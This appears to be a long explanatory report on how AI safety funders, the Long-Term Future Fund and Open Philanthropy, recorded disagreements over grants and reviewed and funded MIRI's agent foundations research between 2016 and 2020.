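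Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh argued that it was a mistake to divide debate about AI into a short-term camp and a long-term camp. Habryka summarised their reasons as follows:

- Some design decisions made today could persist in much more capable AI systems.
- If governments can predict large social changes, such as the automation of jobs, they can prepare for them early.
- Today's norms and institutions will have long-lasting effects.

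Habryka's main objection was that the article's concrete examples of long-term concerns had stakes orders of magnitude lower than the future of the human species. The article's definition included both widespread job losses and AI systems beyond human control, but he thought the examples all belonged with job losses, and he would have called them mid-term issues.

He supported this with a passage by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky warned that people seeking grants would be tempted to argue that AI causes unemployment, unemployment slows growth, slower growth makes countries more hostile, and hostility makes an AI arms race harder to prevent. Each step is plausible, but the total effect may be tiny. To use invented numbers, if each of the three steps after unemployment had a 10% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain would have a probability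 of one in a thousand. A project can therefore have a real connection to catastrophic risk and still have low relevance.

The objection is weaker against Whittlestone's own examples, which need fewer steps. She also wanted to find out which ways of working on current policy were most likely to have a long-run impact. That would include separating strong links from weak ones, which even a sceptic might want someone to do. The value of this work depends largely on whether strong links exist and whether a researcher could identify them in advance.

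Another objection was about regulation. In 2019, Habryka started from the assumption that no government could yet introduce a good AI regulation. If AI systems were required to explain their decisions, he expected developers either to ignore the rule or to suffer serious damage from it, because nobody knew how to define an adequate explanation for a machine learning system. He had similar doubts about requiring a human to make every decision to kill, and quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wasn't sure how much safer the world would be if a 19-year-old had to press a button whenever the instruction appeared on a screen.

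This assumption could explain much of the disagreement. If governments can't make useful rules yet, research on how to influence those rules is worth much less. A manager who was more hopeful about regulation could reasonably score the same application much higher, without disagreeing about Whittlestone's ability or about how dangerous advanced AI might become.

Habryka also feared that the article would make cooperation harder. Unemployment was already politically divisive, and he didn't want long-term risks to become part of the same fight. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh seemed to him to be trying to reconcile two groups of researchers, so they presumably hoped the article would make cooperation easier. Habryka gave reasons for his fear but no evidence about which effect would be larger.

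He added that the institutes' efforts to shape the AI policy debate might do more harm than good, but admitted that criticising one article wasn't enough to justify this claim. Whittlestone hadn't written the article, and he described the addendum as mostly unrelated to her work. But her proposal shared the article's basic idea that short-term policy can have important long-term consequences, so some of his objections apply to it too.

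In the end he supported the grant because he liked the independent thinking on Whittlestone's blog and expected CFI to let her choose her own research, whereas he thought other funders would probably restrict her. He and his colleagues could therefore agree on the grant without agreeing on the value of her proposed project.

The fund later supported two more of Whittlestone's projects. In November 2020, it listed $4,455 for Sam Clarke to help Whittlestone study "mid-term AI impacts". Its May 2021 report includes $6,917 for a research assistant to help Whittlestone and Shahar Avin, by then both at CSER, draw lessons from COVID-19 for preventing global catastrophes. Asya Bergal wrote up that grant and agreed with its rationale, although she expected it to be very difficult to shape how people remember the pandemic. Habryka was still a manager, but Bergal didn't mention his opinion.

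### Support for researchers despite doubts about the research

Habryka also recommended grants for research that he didn't expect to help much. His doubts about this research are reservations rather than dissent, but some of them reveal more about relevance than his dissent over Bye does.

In April 2019, the Long-Term Future Fund gave $30,000 to Alex Turner, a doctoral student working on impact measures, which are meant to stop an AI system from changing the world more than necessary. With a good impact measure, a system built to make paperclips might make a few thousand and leave everything else alone. Habryka thought the research was very unlikely to make much progress on the core problems of AI alignment, the task of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, and he knew several researchers who agreed.

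Habryka admired the way Turner worked. Turner had read many mathematics textbooks, asked for feedback early and tried to solve important problems before mastering all the usual background. Habryka asked readers to treat the grant as an endorsement of this process, not of the research direction.

Even so, he probably wouldn't have recommended the grant, or at least not one so large, without support from other researchers who were excited about impact measures. He feared that without that support, the grant could draw attention away from better approaches. He hadn't studied the field closely enough to put much weight on his own view, so he mostly deferred to theirs. If several managers defer to the same few researchers, they can all agree on a grant even though none has independently judged the work relevant.

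The fund gave Turner another $30,000 in January 2020. By then, according to the Long-Term Future Fund's September 2020 report, Habryka was still sceptical of the approach but substantially more open to it. He added that a promising idea that many people doubt can be a better choice than one everybody already likes, because others are less likely to pursue it. The Long-Term Future Fund's May 2021 report included a third grant of $30,000, and Habryka said there that his views hadn't changed much since the previous September. Turner's three grants totalled $90,000, and each time Habryka was more confident in the researcher than in the approach.

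The case for David Manheim's first grant depended even less on the project itself. In August 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund gave him $30,000 for two or three months' work on how companies and governments might behave as AI becomes more powerful. Habryka expected most academic work on international relations to be poor, although he admitted he had read little of it. He wasn't excited about the project, but supported it because Manheim had a good record of finding important ideas and discussed his thinking openly online.

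Habryka, who recommended the grant, told Manheim to feel free to work on whatever he thought was best, and would have been happy for him to do something other than this research on companies and governments. Someone who saw only the one-line project description would reasonably assume that the fund considered the research important.

The Long-Term Future Fund's May 2021 report lists another $80,000 to Manheim, this time for a group of researchers mapping the uncertainties behind different AI risks. Habryka found the plan rather vague for such a large team. His best guess was that the grant would give several promising people more time to think about AI risk, which seemed worth funding.

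In its September 2020 report, the Long-Term Future Fund described a $75,000 grant to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group in Berkeley, to hire an engineer. Habryka wrote in the report that he doubted safety researchers could do their most valuable work while trying to fit into mainstream machine learning, and he thought most of the other managers didn't share this doubt. He had met authors who had to remove their papers' most important contributions to alignment during peer review. Some had also added simulations with obvious results, which complicated the papers and distracted from the argument.

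Habryka supported the grant anyway. CHAI had helped Rohin Shah, the author of a newsletter on alignment research, to do excellent work, and Habryka hoped it would find others as good. But Shah was about to leave, and Habryka saw around a 20% chance of changing his own mind about future grants to CHAI. He thought the other managers were less likely to change theirs. Adam Gleave, a manager who was also a doctoral student at CHAI, took no part in the discussion or vote. The participating managers had different views of CHAI's research, but there is no sign in Habryka's account that any of them opposed the grant.

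Evan Hubinger, a guest manager in 2021, gave a general argument for this kind of support. He wrote up a $3,273 grant for David Reber to build a working demonstration of a cautious AI agent that the researcher Michael Cohen had helped design. Hubinger suspected that the design's safety guarantees would fail when applied to deep learning, the method behind modern AI systems. But he thought researchers with a good record should have "a sort of tenure", so they could pursue ideas that funders found unconvincing. Cohen had such a record and was excited about working with Reber.

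Managers also funded work of doubtful relevance as an investment in someone's career. In November 2020 the Long-Term Future Fund gave $9,798 to Mrinank Sharma for research on COVID-19 restrictions. Bergal thought the research was unlikely to have strong effects on the long-term future, but wanted to support a promising AI safety researcher. Gleave took a similar risk with a $41,869 grant to an anonymous doctoral student, described in the fund's May 2021 report. None of the student's research so far had focused directly on the long-term future. Gleave saw around a 25% chance that the student wouldn't change direction within three years, and said he would regret the grant if that happened.

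### Alex Zhu's short endorsements

Alex Zhu wrote much less about his doubts. In April 2019 he recommended $30,000 each for Nikhil Kunapuli, Anand Srinivasan and David Girardo, who were independently trying to clarify basic concepts in AI safety. Kunapuli looked for ideas in biology, Srinivasan wanted to prove what particular AI systems can and can't represent, and Girardo drew on several branches of mathematics. In the Long-Term Future Fund's report, Zhu gave almost the same reasons for all three grants, writing that the research directions were promising and that he learned a lot about AI safety whenever he talked to the researchers.

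Zhu added two similar grants in August, $30,000 for Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel and $20,000 for Alexander Siegenfeld, a friend from university. The five grants totaled $140,000, and his accounts of them contain no objections. The contrast with Habryka's account of Turner may reflect stronger agreement, or only a difference in how the two men wrote.

Elsewhere in the August report, while explaining a grant to Joar Skalse, Habryka called conceptual clarification his best guess at the most important type of alignment research. This is some evidence that he thought conceptual research of this kind was relevant, but he didn't say whether he thought Zhu's grantees would do it well.

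The outside support for these grants came largely from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment. One of its researchers, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, recommended Girardo and Siegenfeld. MIRI had offered Gietelink Oldenziel an internship, and its researchers would assess the work of the other four. They were well placed to understand that work but also likely to share Zhu's view that it mattered. A reviewer who doubted the whole approach would have been a more independent check.

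One of Zhu's accounts does include a second manager's opinion. He recommended $23,000 for Stag Lynn to develop various skills, and Lynn was living with him when the fund made the grant. To compensate for the conflict of interest, Zhu printed comments from Habryka, who also knew Lynn and, like Zhu, was positive about him.

### Four decisions on AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp helps aspiring AI safety researchers form teams, work on a project online for several weeks and then meet in person. The fund's reports include four grants to the camp between April 2019 and May 2021, totaling $180,000. Habryka wrote up all four, so changes in the published opinion of the camp mostly reflect changes in his own opinion.

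In April 2019 the camp received $25,000. Habryka had heard broadly good things from participants but wasn't sure that earlier camps had produced significant results. Conflict had spoiled the experience for many people in the past, and he thought a serious conflict was the most likely way for the grant to cause great harm. He also worried that a mediocre camp could become the centre of alignment research in Europe.

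Nicole Ross, who worked on a separate grants programme at CEA, had also considered funding the camp. The two teams decided that the Long-Term Future Fund should make the grant, and the fund included her concerns in its report. She feared that talented people might have a bad experience and lose interest in AI safety, and that the organisers might struggle to handle a problem as serious as sexual harassment. The fund has rarely published reservations from another grantmaker.

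Habryka said he would want to talk to the organisers much more before renewing the grant. They applied again sooner than he had expected, and he didn't find time for the conversation. In August the Long-Term Future Fund gave the camp $41,000 anyway. Habryka was less certain about this than about any other grant he recommended in that round. He had low expectations for most work of this kind, had seen little evidence about the previous two camps, and suspected that participants weren't getting enough guidance from experienced researchers.

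After approving the grant, the fund manager discovered that some of the feedback he had relied on was about a different event that shared some organisers. He added this to the report and said he wouldn't fund another camp without spending significantly more time investigating.

The third grant, $29,000 for a camp in Toronto, came only three months later. Habryka had contacted more past participants, and their responses were quite positive overall. He had also begun to think such events were more important than he had believed. His explanation was a few sentences long, so it's hard to tell how thorough the new investigation was.

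He did more before the fourth grant, of $85,000, partly because the fund had become the camp's most reliable supporter. He surveyed some past participants and spoke to others who later did promising work. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's May 2021 report, some had benefited greatly, and none had noticed any substantial harm. At worst, they thought the camp had been a slightly worse use of their time than the alternative.

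This was reassuring but not conclusive. Ross had worried that a bad experience might make people leave the field, and such people may be harder to find or less willing to answer a survey. Habryka also still thought the camp provided too little guidance and saw little sign of improvement.

He therefore still held his criticism of the camp's quality after two years and four grants. His view of how much the field needed such events had changed more. He now believed that newcomers wanted more of them than he had realised, and that few similar programmes existed. Since he didn't expect a better camp to appear if this one closed, he was willing to fund it despite its weakness.

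### Disagreements about money and other traces of doubt

Sometimes a manager expressed doubt by recommending a smaller amount. Anthony Aguirre asked for $150,000 to expand Metaculus, a website where people forecast events, and in April 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund gave him $70,000. Habryka thought the site would struggle without a full-time leader and hoped the grant would help Aguirre hire one. A year later, Metaculus had a full-time leader, Habryka was much more enthusiastic, and the fund gave it another $65,000. Habryka praised MIRI highly in 2019 but recommended just $50,000, and his only objection to giving more was that it already had solid funding.

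Two funds also reached different decisions about Kocherga, a café in Moscow that hosted events for people interested in rationality and effective altruism. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers in April 2019 thought it was a slightly better fit for the EA Meta Fund, another member of EA Funds, but gave it $50,000 after that fund turned it down. They didn't explain why the Meta Fund had declined, so the two funds may have disagreed about the project, or the Meta Fund may have had a different remit or too little money.

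The Long-Term Future Fund's April 2020 report also describes doubts that managers had before deciding on a grant. Pablo Stafforini had asked for $17,000 to start an encyclopedia of effective altruism. The managers were sceptical at first because earlier attempts had failed and he hadn't explained who would maintain this one. Jonas Vollmer, an adviser to the fund, sent him questions and suggestions, and the answers reduced Vollmer's doubts. Vollmer still gave the encyclopedia a 35% chance of being well maintained in the longer term, but thought that was high enough to justify the cost.

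In November 2020, the Long-Term Future Fund gave up to $40,000 to a doctoral student who wanted to remain anonymous, and this once the managers reported that their support was unanimous. Anonymity made it harder for donors to hold them to account, so they disclosed their agreement and asked Rohin Shah, who was unaffiliated with the fund, to review the grant. They had no similar reason to report unanimity for ordinary grants, so the lack of such a statement elsewhere doesn't imply a split vote.

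The Long-Term Future Fund's May 2021 report comes closest to publishing a vote count in its entry on John Wentworth, who received $35,000 to test whether AI systems learn the same concepts that people use. Four of the six managers gave the grant the highest possible score, one gave it a lower score and one didn't score it. The report doesn't give the lower score, which could have reflected anything from mild enthusiasm to strong opposition. If the scale still ran from −5 to +5, even a −5 would have left an average of (5 + 5 + 5 + 5 − 5) ÷ 5 = 3, well above the 2.0 that grants needed at the time.

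The table lists the main disagreements and doubts. "Person" includes the quality of an organisation and the evidence that it can do the work.

| Grant | Who differed | Ground | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chris Chambers, $36,635 | Habryka was less keen than other managers (dissent) | Harm if the format became compulsory; some doubt about relevance | Funded |
| Jess Whittlestone, $75,080 | Habryka was less keen than other managers (dissent) | Relevance and harm | Funded, with two small grants for later projects |
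| Lynette Bye, $23,000 | Habryka was less keen than other managers (dissent) | Person | Funded |
| Alex Turner, $30,000 | Habryka doubted an approach that other researchers liked (reservation) | Relevance | Funded and renewed twice |
| David Manheim, $30,000 | Habryka was not excited by the project (reservation) | Relevance and the quality of the field | Funded, with $80,000 for a later project |
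| CHAI, $75,000 | Habryka had doubts that most other managers did not share (reservation) | Relevance | Funded, with $48,000 in 2021 |
| David Reber, $3,273 | Hubinger doubted a design that Cohen supported (reservation) | Relevance | Funded |
| AI Safety Camp, $25,000 | Habryka and Ross (reservations) | Person and harm | Funded and renewed three times |
| Metaculus, $70,000 | Habryka would not recommend the full request (reservation) | Person and money | Received less than half, then another $65,000 |
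| Kocherga, $50,000 | The EA Meta Fund declined it | Not stated | Funded by the LTFF |

The reports record dissent much less often than reservations. Of the 112 writeups in the seven reports from April 2019 to May 2021, only the three on Chambers, Whittlestone and Bye include dissent. This count excludes two small grants from November 2020 and all later reports, including the 2024 report, in which Linch Zhang described some of his colleagues' objections.

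All three cases come from the same manager and the same report. If a supporter had written those accounts instead, the count could easily have been zero even though the disagreements were the same, so three out of 112 is not an estimate of how often the managers disagreed.

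## Open Philanthropy's expert review of MIRI

Habryka's three dissents give one manager's opinions, formed in limited time. Open Philanthropy put far more work into a single decision in 2016, when it was considering a grant to MIRI. It asked 12 technical experts to review MIRI's research and later published nine of their reviews. It also drew separate conclusions about how relevant the research was and how much progress MIRI had made, which a single score like the LTFF's would have combined.

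### What agent foundations research tried to do

MIRI's main research programme at the time was Agent Foundations. Its researchers wanted a mathematical theory of how an ideal reasoner should form beliefs and make decisions. They hoped the theory would help people design powerful AI systems whose reasoning they could understand and trust.

One problem MIRI worked on was logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what someone already knows but would take too long to work out. One reviewer gave the example of the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi. Under ordinary probability theory, the statement that this digit is 7 has a probability of either 0 or 1, because the definition of pi settles it. But nobody can compute the digit, so a sensible reasoner would give each of the ten possibilities a probability of about 1/10, adding up to 1. MIRI wanted a general method for assigning such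 probabilities.

MIRI also studied how a system can reason reliably about systems like itself. For example, a program might install a new version of itself only after proving that the new version is safe. Gödel's incompleteness theorems show that a sufficiently strong, consistent logical system can't prove its own consistency, so the program can't simply prove that a successor using the same logic will reason soundly. One of MIRI's papers gives a partial solution. If the first program starts with a strong enough mathematical assumption, it can trust its successor, which can trust its own successor, and so on for any fixed number of steps.

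Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, explained in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016) that logic was the best tool mathematicians had for describing what computer programs do, though MIRI didn't expect anyone to build real AI systems out of theorem provers. Soares doubted that people could make a smarter-than-human system's reasoning reliable without understanding it in principle.

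Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's program officer for AI risk, later reconstructed the case in three steps: people may be unable to correct an advanced AI system once it becomes capable enough, designers who don't understand how such a system ought to reason will make many mistakes, and even minor mistakes could be catastrophic. Soares preferred to talk about early choices that look small but make a system very hard to align later. He compared them to an early 1970s decision about how the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text, which still causes security flaws.

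### Five results and twelve reviewers

Nick Beckstead, another program officer, led the investigation. MIRI sent Open Philanthropy five results from the previous 18 months:

- *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, the paper on programs that trust their successors (the reflection paper);
- *Inductive Coherence*, on giving consistent probabilities to unproved mathematical statements (the coherence paper);
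- *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, on learning to predict when the right answers may arrive very late (the delays paper);
- *Optimal Predictors*, an unfinished draft by Vadim Kosoy;
- logical induction, a new result that MIRI hadn't yet written up.

Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favoured newer staff, because it wanted to know what the next person MIRI hired might achieve. The selection also avoided MIRI's older work with Paul Christiano, one of the reviewers. But it made the sample less suitable for judging MIRI at its best.

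The four technical advisors were Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, and two of them reviewed each paper except logical induction. Open Philanthropy also recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. Two of them read each of the other papers except the reflection paper, for which it was hard to find even one suitable person. These assignments add up to seven outside reviews, although Open Philanthropy counted eight outside reviewers. MIRI wanted to keep logical induction confidential, so only Christiano and Dewey reviewed it, after an in-person presentation.

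Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda, especially its relevance to safer AI, and talked to MIRI's staff many times. Finally, Beckstead, Dewey, the advisors and Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, met for a day to discuss the quality and relevance of the research.

In an email that Soares published, Beckstead said the outside reviewers would assess whether the arguments were reasonable, how new and difficult the results were, and whether they improved understanding of reasoning with limited computing power. They would not assess whether the work reduced AI risk. The advisors judged that, along with how far each result advanced MIRI's own agenda. The review's evidence about relevance to catastrophic risk therefore comes from four advisors and a few staff, not from 12 independent experts.

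### Whether the research was relevant

The advisors generally didn't think solving MIRI's research problems would be crucial for reducing the risk. Some thought solutions could help but would be hard to find, and some thought versions of the research could have significant value if MIRI pursued them effectively. Open Philanthropy concluded that the agenda had little potential compared with other research it might fund, but called this conclusion particularly tentative.

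The advisors agreed most strongly that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if someone used deep learning to build transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) within 20 years. They could still disagree about the work's overall relevance, because that also depends on how likely this scenario is. If the research were worth 0 in this scenario and 10 in every other, an advisor who gave the scenario an 80% chance should value the research at 2, while one who gave it a 30% chance should value it at 7.

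Christiano tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work and had thought about the relevant topics for longer than the other advisors. Open Philanthropy counted his experience as a reason to doubt its own conclusion, since he might see connections that the others missed. This is reasonable, but people also tend to spend years on questions they already find promising, which could explain both his experience and his optimism.

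Outsiders can check some of this in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), which contains five outside reviews and four by advisors, including both advisors' reviews of the reflection paper. One advisor called the work "Fairly typical" in how promising it was for safety, and the other "Less promising than usual".

Their reasons differed less than their ratings. Both doubted that practical AI systems would ever run into this logical obstacle, but thought the paper made some progress if the obstacle was real. The more favourable advisor compared the paper with other work in a field where most research depends on speculative assumptions. To this advisor, the paper's assumptions seemed moderately less plausible than some others, but the case for its relevance was significantly stronger if they held, which could make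 up for the lower plausibility.

The less favourable advisor thought that if the obstacle ever mattered, there would probably be easier ways around it and more time to find them. The same advisor thought the reflection paper seemed to be the most impressive MIRI work they knew of. A funder who had asked only for an overall grade would not have seen that these two judgements differed.

The advisor who reviewed the coherence paper placed it somewhere between "No special claim to relevance" and "Less promising than usual", and the advisor on the delays paper couldn't choose between the same two labels. One of the four advisors didn't give permission to publish, so the public ratings may be more or less positive than the full set.

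The review of the coherence paper gives the clearest technical argument against relevance. The paper guarantees that a system's probabilities will respect certain logical patterns, given enough time to compute. But a system can be safe without ever noticing a pattern if it is honest about its uncertainty, and the guarantee doesn't prevent a system from being confidently wrong when it has to act early. The advisor was more excited about a recent improvement to a common learning algorithm that stopped it from systematically overestimating how good its situation was.

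Soares agreed that this was a good kind of research. He thought existing machine learning researchers were well placed to do it, so MIRI would add less by joining them than by working on problems those researchers were likely to neglect. Part of his answer is therefore about whether others would do the work anyway, rather than how relevant it is.

### How much progress MIRI had made

Reviewers inside and outside Open Philanthropy mostly found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, the advisors thought the papers together represented about as much research as an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision, and that a supervised student would be much more productive. The comparison was harsh for an organisation that spent about $2 million a year, although it covered only the selected results.

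The reflection paper was the main exception. Its outside reviewer estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately, and called the results an important milestone. The reviewer still wanted to see the method work on real software that updates itself, which the paper hadn't attempted.

Both outside reviewers of the delays paper were unimpressed, but they disagreed about some basic facts:

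- One thought an expert could reproduce the results in a couple of weeks and would need another month or two to write a correct proof. The other thought a competent graduate student could do it "in a day or two".
- One listed a series of earlier papers on delayed feedback and pointed out that some of them already allowed unlimited delays. The other knew of no earlier work on unlimited delays and called the setup "pretty novel".
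- One identified specific gaps in the proof of the main theorem. The other complained more generally about loose arguments.

The written reviews show that these reviewers reached similar verdicts partly for incompatible reasons, and that at least one of them didn't know the literature on delays well. If they had only given the paper a score, they would have looked consistent.

Reviewers were also unenthusiastic about the coherence paper. One outside reviewer raised five objections, including that the method would take impossibly long to run, and thought MIRI's researchers had "no real computer science sensibilities". But this reviewer was enthusiastic about the general area and warned that they hadn't read MIRI's other papers carefully. The second reviewer considered the paper's importance largely subjective and accepted that others might be more impressed.

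*Optimal Predictors* received very mixed reviews, according to Open Philanthropy. It divided the experts more than any other paper they reviewed, but the reviews stayed private because the paper was an unpublished draft.

Even the public reviews weren't fully independent. The advisor who reviewed the delays paper talked to other reviewers, learned of another way logical uncertainty might matter for safety, and added a paragraph to the review. The advisor remained unconvinced by the paper, but the discussion had changed at least part of the review before Open Philanthropy summarised the results.

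### Why the grant was $500,000

If Open Philanthropy had wanted MIRI to grow as fast as possible, it would have recommended about $1.5 million a year, probably for two years, which would have paid for four to six more full-time researchers. It decided against this mainly because of its doubts about the research, but it didn't think those doubts ruled out a grant. It wrote that a case could be made for any figure between nothing and $1.5 million a year.

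Open Philanthropy chose to grant $500,000 for one year, about a quarter of MIRI's budget, because it thought that amount would best signal its attitude toward MIRI. It saw substantial value in MIRI but didn't want to endorse it so strongly as to meet all its funding needs. It also expected to give similar amounts to academic researchers in the field who were strong but not among the very strongest.

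Several reasons for the grant had little to do with the five results. MIRI had written in depth about the problem of giving AI systems the right values as early as 2001, when few others paid attention, and the advisors and decision-makers generally agreed that it deserved some support for this. Part of the money compensated MIRI's senior staff for their time on the review. Open Philanthropy also expected MIRI to bring more people into safety research and to look for ways standard approaches could fail.

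Uncertainty about the technical judgement also pushed the amount up. If MIRI's research was better than it looked, other funders were unlikely to support it, so the grant could make a large difference. Against this, Open Philanthropy thought MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream researchers more dismissive of the risks, and expected that this could happen again.

A grant is a poor measure of how relevant the funder thinks the research is when it partly rewards past work, pays for staff time and sends a signal. Without the written explanation, $500,000 from a major funder would have looked like simple approval.

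### MIRI's predictions and reply

Before the outside reviews began, Beckstead asked Soares to predict their verdicts. The table gives the chances Soares assigned to a good, middling or bad verdict from an outside reviewer, with a summary of what happened. Soares warned that he hadn't thought very hard about the numbers.

| Result | Good | Middling | Bad | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection paper | 10% | 65% | 25% | One favourable review |
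| Coherence paper | 20% | 60% | 20% | Two unimpressed reviews |
| Delays paper | 8% | 57% | 35% | Two negative reviews |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 25% | 35% | 40% | Very mixed reviews from outsiders and advisors |

In its public response, MIRI (2016) described the reviews as generally negative but their criticisms as reasonable, and said the reviews mostly matched these predictions. That is fair, with two exceptions. Soares had put only a 10% chance on the kind of praise the reflection paper received. He had also written that he would be quite surprised if anyone called the delays result incorrect, but a reviewer did. He conceded that the proof was a bit lax, and MIRI published clarifications.

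Soares agreed with almost all of the harshest review of the delays paper. He wrote that the result was easy to get and that neither it nor the coherence paper was especially compelling alone. The coherence paper offered a simple way to respect logical relationships between statements, and the delays paper offered a simple way to learn from patterns in past answers. MIRI was surprised to find that the two methods didn't fit together, and trying to combine them led to logical induction. Soares had counted the two papers as a single result, but the reviewers assessed them separately.

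Eliezer Yudkowsky, by then a senior researcher at MIRI, had argued more generally before the review that progress in AI safety mostly meant stating problems clearly enough for people to see that they were unsolved. He expected good solutions to have simple cores that would seem obvious to a reviewer who hadn't struggled with the problem. He also thought difficult proofs were often a sign that researchers were still confused. If he was right, asking how hard a result was to obtain could favour the wrong papers.

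MIRI's predictions affect how much a bad review should count. Soares gave an 80% chance that an outside reviewer would find the coherence paper middling or bad, even though he thought it was a useful step. As an invented figure for illustration, suppose an unimportant paper would get such a verdict 95% of the time. Someone who thought the paper had a 50% chance of being important should then lower that probability only to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.95), or about 46%, after a middling or bad review.

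But if experts will probably be unimpressed whether or not MIRI is making progress, their reviews can't do much to help a funder distinguish useful work from useless work. Open Philanthropy responded by giving MIRI more time. It expected to renew the grant after a year, but by the second year it would probably want an easier case to evaluate, impressive results from MIRI's newer work on machine learning, or some other new benefit.

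Soares thought he and the advisors agreed that the people who first built smarter-than-human AI probably wouldn't understand its reasoning well. He thought they disagreed about how hard it would be to make AI safe without that understanding, and about whether basic research could change which kind of AI came first. Neither question is about the quality of a particular paper, so better paper reviews wouldn't have settled them.

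### Dewey's estimate

In 2017 Dewey published his own assessment, which is the closest Open Philanthropy came to showing how one evaluator weighed the evidence. Colleagues, advisors and MIRI staff had commented on a draft, and some disagreed with him or with one another. He took their comments seriously and thought some parts of his account were very likely wrong, but he published it without heavy revision so that others could respond to a clear statement of what he believed.

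He estimated about a 20% chance that research of this kind would significantly help people build aligned AI if it reached a high level of maturity and few people worked on other approaches to alignment. He doubted that early advanced systems would fit MIRI's mathematical descriptions, and few AI researchers had become strong supporters of the work.

When he took other approaches into account, his estimate fell to around 10%. He was more hopeful about training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve. If that worked, he thought, MIRI's theory would add little. His view of other people's research therefore halved his estimate, and two evaluators who read MIRI's papers the same way could still differ by that much.

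Dewey relied heavily on other people's judgement. He called the advisors' assessment probably the most important evidence about how AI researchers saw the work. MIRI's staff, whom he considered thoughtful, were also much more optimistic than he was. He thought it would be a mistake to put the chance that they were closer to the truth as low as 1%, so he raised his estimate, which means his 10% isn't independent of their views.

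Dewey found one argument for discounting the experts' lack of interest fairly convincing. He was pretty sure that MIRI's work on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, was a significant advance, though few professional philosophers had taken it up. He blamed their lack of interest on social factors and poor communication, and the same could be true of the work on AI. However, he knew a few experts in philosophy who had studied MIRI's ideas seriously and thought highly of them, while he had no comparable endorsement from AI researchers.

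A 10% chance was enough to make him excited about supporting some of this research, partly because few others would pay for it. But he thought MIRI was about the right size for the purpose and was ambivalent about paying for it to grow.

### One favourable review and a larger grant

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy renewed its support for MIRI with $3.75 million over three years. The new rate of $1.25 million a year was two and a half times the previous one, and Open Philanthropy intended it to cover about half of MIRI's budget.

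The main new evidence was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher, whom Open Philanthropy did not name. The researcher was interested in AI safety, had an outstanding reputation in machine learning, and had the confidence of at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisors. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody with similar qualifications who was about as excited about MIRI's technical work.

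Open Philanthropy also had a reason for a bigger grant that was unrelated to MIRI's research. In 2016 it had made few grants in AI safety, so a large one to MIRI could have looked like a special endorsement. By late 2017 it had made several more, so it worried less about this.

Open Philanthropy's overall judgement of the research's relevance changed less than its funding did. After weighing the advisors' opinions and arguments, it was still sceptical, but it had become more confident that the research had a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable. A funder can think a project will probably fail and still give it more money once a large success seems like a real possibility.

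Two outsiders had bet $1,000 on whether Open Philanthropy's next evaluation of MIRI's research would be more favourable, and the sceptic conceded after Open Philanthropy renewed MIRI's grant. It is reasonable to read the renewal as a more favourable evaluation, but it does not clearly show that the advisors had changed their minds.

The unnamed researcher came close to being a champion, an evaluator whose strong support leads to a grant that others would not have made. But the researcher had no vote, and Open Philanthropy said it wouldn't generally give a comparable grant to any lab on the basis of such support alone. The review mattered because it added technical support to an existing case for the grant, based on MIRI's history, values and unusual perspective.

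It is hard to say whether this researcher disagreed with the 2016 reviewers. Only Christiano among them had reviewed logical induction, which MIRI considered much more significant than the papers the others had read. The researcher may have had different standards, or may just have read better work. Luck could also have played a part, because a funder that keeps looking for a qualified enthusiast is more likely to find one. If each of ten qualified people had an independent 10% chance of being enthusiastic, the chance of finding at least one enthusiast would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

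### Committee votes in 2019 and 2020

For the next two grants, Open Philanthropy used a committee vote instead of the usual recommendation by one program officer. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes a small group of staff and outside advisors who knew the organisations well. They read material from each organisation, met to discuss it, and voted on how to divide a set budget among several grantees, though they could also choose to save some of it. Open Philanthropy averaged their votes.

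MIRI was in the committee's first round. MIRI (2019) announced a grant of $2,112,500 over two years, and Open Philanthropy increased the award to $2,652,500 in November 2019. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) gives the award date as February 2019, when the 2017 grant still had more than a year to run.

The 2020 grant, $7,703,750 over two years, was the largest MIRI had received. Together with the second half of the 2019 award, it came to $4.38 million a year, roughly 60% of MIRI's expected budget, according to MIRI (2020). Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* (2020) gives a smaller figure, $6,243,750, because the rest was supposed to come from Ben Delo, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur. After prosecutors charged Delo, Open Philanthropy dropped the partnership, and Moskovitz and Tuna provided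 all the money.

| Grant | Amount | What determined the amount | View of MIRI's research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 for one year | A wish to signal partial support | Strong reservations |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 over three years | About half of MIRI's budget | Still sceptical, but with more hope of a very large success |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 over two years | Average of committee votes | Pros and cons much as before |
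| February 2020 | $7,703,750 over two years | Average of committee votes | Pros and cons much as before |

Open Philanthropy's annual funding for MIRI rose almost ninefold between the 2016 and 2020 grants. Yet it wrote in 2019 that its view of the basic pros and cons of funding MIRI was much the same as in its earlier accounts, and it repeated that wording in 2020. The decision-makers, their method, the budget they were dividing and MIRI's size had all changed, so the amounts don't show how anyone's view of MIRI's relevance developed.

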